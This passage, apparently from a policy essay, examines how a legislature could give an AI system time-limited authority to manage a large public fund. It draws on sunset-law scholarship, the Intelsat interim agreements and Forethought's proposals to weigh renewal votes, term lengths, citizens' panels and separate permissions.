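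The vote also has to happen automatically. House and Senate rules already forbid Congress to fund expired programs, but they are enforced only if a member objects, and Adler and Walker report that apparently nobody does. They suggest trade agreements as a model, because Congress has at times bound itself to approve or reject them without amendments or a filibuster, the Senate tactic of prolonging debate. A similar rule could require a vote on the AI's renewal on a fixed day, even if the committee chair opposed holding one.

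A vote without amendments has the same drawback as the superintendent's take-it-or-leave-it offer. Whoever drafted the renewal could add a higher fee or looser limits, and the legislature would have to accept them or reject the whole renewal. A mild default limits how much the drafter could gain. The law could limit it further by making the automatic vote a choice between the existing terms and the index, so that any new power for the AI would need an ordinary bill.

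### Expiry for the authority but not the safeguards

Adler and Walker want regular reauthorization because agencies often use old laws for purposes that the legislators who passed them never considered. For example, Congress last made major changes to the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency later had to apply it to climate change. An AI manager's mandate could become outdated in the same way if it let the AI buy any listed security and new kinds of securities were later listed. However, Adler and Walker do not want every law to expire, and they call a single sunset rule for all agencies "bold, yet foolish".

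They argue that Congress, which critics say lacks the time and expertise, could hire more staff and spread the deadlines over several years. They respond to worries about uncertainty by saying that existing rules could survive a lapse and that everyone would know the dates in advance. They accept that interest groups would lobby at each renewal, but argue that these groups already lobby agencies, where fewer people notice. This last argument is weaker for a fund like Norway's, where a renewal vote could bring lobbying into decisions that had largely been free of it.

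Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* makes a narrower case for expiry dates in financial law. Legislators usually pass such laws during a crisis, when voters demand action and nobody yet understands the causes. They often turn to old proposals designed for other problems. The resulting laws are hard to correct. Congress took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking. It took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one costly auditing rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

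Romano, a law professor at Yale, would therefore give these laws an expiry date and a required review, and let regulators grant exemptions and run small experiments. A government could run such an experiment by first letting an AI manage 1 percent of the fund. It could also set a short expiry date for any change it makes to the AI's powers during a market crash. Romano warns against simply trusting the industry's expertise, because international rules that let banks rely on their own risk ratings failed in the financial crisis. The same warning applies to letting a supplier evaluate its own AI.

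Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, sees a different pattern after financial crises (2018). Public anger produces dramatic reforms, and then the industry gradually weakens them until little may remain. He traces this cycle back to the South Sea Bubble, the share-price crash of 1720. He thought it was under way again in the United States, though apparently not in Europe. Many reforms in the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had gone unused or been weakened.

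Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) argues that even groups that usually represent investors may side with the financial industry, because limits on risk can reduce lending and jobs. If Coffee is right, an expiry date on a financial reform would help the industry. Its lobbyists would only have to block renewal after most voters had stopped paying attention, which is easier than winning a repeal.

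Romano and Coffee may both be right, because a law can be hard to repeal even while regulators enforce it less and less. The implications for an AI manager depend on whether the expiring law restricts a company or empowers it. Banks gain freedom when a law restricting them expires, but a company whose AI runs a public fund loses that business when the law authorizing it expires. Coffee's argument is therefore a reason to put an expiry date on the AI's authority but not on the limits, audits and disclosure rules that bind it.

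Coffee's pattern would still cause trouble at renewal, because the supplier would attend every hearing and most citizens would not. But with an open-ended appointment, the supplier would keep its contract without attending any hearings. Renewal makes citizens worse off mainly if the supplier can use it to loosen the safeguards, as several groups are trying to do with the US Export-Import Bank. This is another reason to limit the automatic vote to the existing terms.

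*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that a rule's results, and not only its age, should determine whether it needs a new justification. American agencies estimate a major rule's costs and benefits before they issue it, but seldom check the estimate afterwards. Under Manns's proposal, each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would check it at regular intervals. If the rule had done more harm than good, the agency would have to withdraw it, change it or justify it again. Manns suggests starting with a pilot study.

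A similar trigger could bring forward an AI manager's renewal, but investment returns would make a poor trigger. Suppose the difference between the AI's return and the index varies by 0.4 points a year, roughly what Norway's manager expected in 2025. Suppose also that the law requires an early vote if the AI falls 1.6 points behind over four years. An AI with no skill would trigger a vote only about 2 percent of the time. But an AI whose choices lost an average of 0.2 points a year, or $2 billion on this fund, would trigger one only about 16 percent of the time.

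Costs, turnover and breaches of the mandate would make better triggers, but even these would catch only problems that somebody had thought to list. They could supplement a fixed renewal date but not replace it.

### Interim agreements for satellites and AI

Proposals to put time limits on AI's authority mostly concern much greater powers than running a fund. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that advanced AI could be used to enforce commitments indefinitely. It suggests that major new laws and institutions should therefore need reauthorization, perhaps after 20 years or after computers have done a certain amount of work. In its view, temporary rules make most sense for questions that people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights to give AI systems.

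Measuring the AI's term in computation instead of years would have some advantages, because a term fixed in years would cover more and more decisions as the AI got faster. But reviewers would still need just as many years of market results. A computing limit would therefore be more useful for scheduling checks on the AI's behaviour than for setting the length of its mandate.

The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 as an international organisation to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the founders reached agreement quickly by making the first terms temporary. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and COMSAT, an American company, managed the system. European governments accepted this partly because they expected their own technology to improve before they negotiated permanent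 terms.

The permanent terms changed the balance of power by capping the American vote at 40 percent and taking management away from COMSAT. This is an encouraging precedent for a government that wants to try an AI manager without committing to it forever.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) had no sunset clause. It required a report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report, with the aim of having new terms in force by 1 January 1970. If the negotiators missed that date, the interim terms continued until new ones replaced them.

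The new terms took effect in February 1973, three years late. The United States had wanted to keep the interim terms for as long as possible, and COMSAT stayed on as manager until 1979 under a transition period. An AI's supplier would likewise benefit from slow negotiations if the AI kept its authority while they went on. Any Intelsat member could withdraw on three months' notice, which gave members some protection that citizens would lack.

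Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. A draft treaty, which its author describes as work in progress, would set up an international project on interim terms. Permanent terms would follow within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

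The United States would have 52 percent of the votes in the meantime, which gives it a reason to argue that AGI has not arrived. The draft lets an expert committee decide whether it has, if necessary, and the 2045 date limits how long a dispute could cause delay, but the clause sets no penalty for missing the deadline. A fund's law could also combine an event with a final date, but it should add that the manager's authority lapses by default if it is not renewed by the deadline.

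### The length of the term

Adler and Walker would let legislative committees choose the length of each term. New programs might get a few years, and programs that are slow to set up or prone to brinkmanship might get ten or more. Kysar doubts that legislators can tell which length is best, and argues that expiry dates make planning harder for everyone affected.

The main argument for a long term is that it gives people fewer chances to block renewal. Over 24 years, a four-year term creates six deadlines and a twelve-year term creates two. A long term also lets the manager hold investments that pay off slowly. The argument for a short term is that in twelve years an AI system could change almost completely, and two or three elections might pass before anyone had to vote on renewing it.

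Investment skill is a poor basis for choosing the length of the term, because it can take 16 years or more to show, which is too long to wait to check costs or compliance. Four or five years seems reasonable if the default is mild, since extra deadlines would then be fairly harmless. A harsh default would make each deadline damaging enough to justify a longer term.

The renewal date should also be well away from an election. A renewal vote just before an election would get the most public attention, but candidates might promise to spend the fund or to sack its manager after one bad year. A renewal vote just after an election could let defeated members decide, as may happen with the Export-Import Bank this December. In a country that holds elections every four years, a renewal vote 18 months after each one would give new members time to learn about the fund and voters another 30 months to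 judge their decision.

In countries that can hold elections early, if the law set the renewal 18 months after the latest election, a government could postpone it by calling another. A final limit of, say, six years would prevent repeated postponement.

### Who should decide

A legislature is the obvious body to renew the authority, since it can question officials and voters can remove its members. But it also gives opponents the most chances to block a renewal, especially if it has two chambers. A fund's law could require a vote in only one chamber, which would reduce hold-up but remove a check on careless renewal.

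A referendum would let the fund's owners decide directly. No single voter could trade a yes vote for a new road, and no chair could keep the matter off the ballot if the law fixed the date. But voters could only accept or reject the proposal, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, so whoever wrote the question would have considerable power, especially if rejection triggered a harsh default. Referendums are also expensive, and many people would have to vote on a fund they knew little about. They seem better suited to the first decision to let an AI manage the fund than to every later renewal.

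A citizens' panel is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and decide, like a jury. Its members don't run for office, so a supplier could not influence them with campaign donations. But nobody elected them, and they would depend heavily on whoever selected the evidence. A supplier would need to persuade only 26 members of a panel of 50. The limits on the AI's evidence would therefore need to be at least as strict for a panel as for a legislature.

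The panel could also act as a backup for the legislature. It would publish a recommendation three months before the deadline, and that recommendation would take effect if the legislature failed to vote. A chair who blocked the vote would then hand the decision to the panel instead of causing a lapse. The block could prevent renewal only if the panel had recommended against renewal, because the legislature would then need a vote to overrule the panel.

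### The whole mandate or separate permissions

Legislators could credibly threaten to withhold a small permission, such as the one that lets Norway's fund buy property, even if they would never dismiss the manager. If unlisted companies made up 5 percent of the $1,000 billion fund and permission to buy them lapsed, the AI could buy no more of them, but it would still manage the other $950 billion.

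Congress took a similar approach to the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law. According to Adler and Walker, the 2006 renewal made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent and kept expiry dates for the other two, which covered roving surveillance and business records. In 2011 Congress extended the remaining temporary powers for four years and changed only the date. In 2015 it let them expire for a day and then passed substantial reforms. Putting expiry dates on only a few provisions can lead to a careful review without risking the rest of the law, though it does not guarantee one.

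Separate permissions also create more deadlines. If a mandate had ten parts, each with a five-year term and its own renewal date, legislators would face an average of two renewals a year. They would probably stop paying attention, and lobbyists for particular industries would know when to approach them. Some permissions depend on each other. An AI that can buy foreign shares but has lost permission to trade currencies cannot protect the fund against a fall in those shares' currencies.

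A workable compromise would be to hold all the votes on one day, with separate votes on the few permissions that carry unusual risks, such as borrowing or buying unlisted assets, and a single vote on the rest of the mandate. Each permission would have its own default if it were not renewed. For unlisted assets, the default should be a halt to new purchases, because a forced sale would attract low offers.

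### Short extensions and unrelated demands

A short extension can prevent an accidental lapse when a report is late or a government has just fallen. But every extension sets a new deadline, which creates another chance to demand concessions. Under the index default, a 60-day lapse would cost the $1,000 billion fund about $500 million, so there is little need for more than one extension. If a lapse stopped payments instead, 60 days would withhold about $6.6 billion, and legislators would probably grant as many extensions as they needed to avoid it.

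The law could allow one extension of 60 days on the existing terms, but legislators who want a second can usually change the law by the same majority that passed it. Adler and Walker address the same problem in congressional rules. They suggest making the prohibition automatic but letting a majority override it, so that people who want an exception have to win a public vote. The fund's trading software could help by ending the AI's permission on the original date unless officials entered a new date.

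A legislature could also ban unrelated matters from the renewal bill. Members then couldn't hide the renewal in a large spending bill or use it to pass something that would fail by itself. The argument against a ban is that legislatures often reach agreement by bargaining across subjects. Adler and Walker regard such deal-making as a normal part of passing laws. For example, supporters of the Export-Import Bank ended its 2015 lapse by putting the renewal into a highway bill.

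A ban would prevent that kind of rescue, but an automatic vote would leave little need for it. The ban would also not prevent every hold-up. It would not have stopped Dan Patrick in Texas, because the bills he wanted were separate from the Medical Board's renewal. An automatic vote on a fixed day would have taken away his power to delay the renewal, although he could still have asked senators to vote no.
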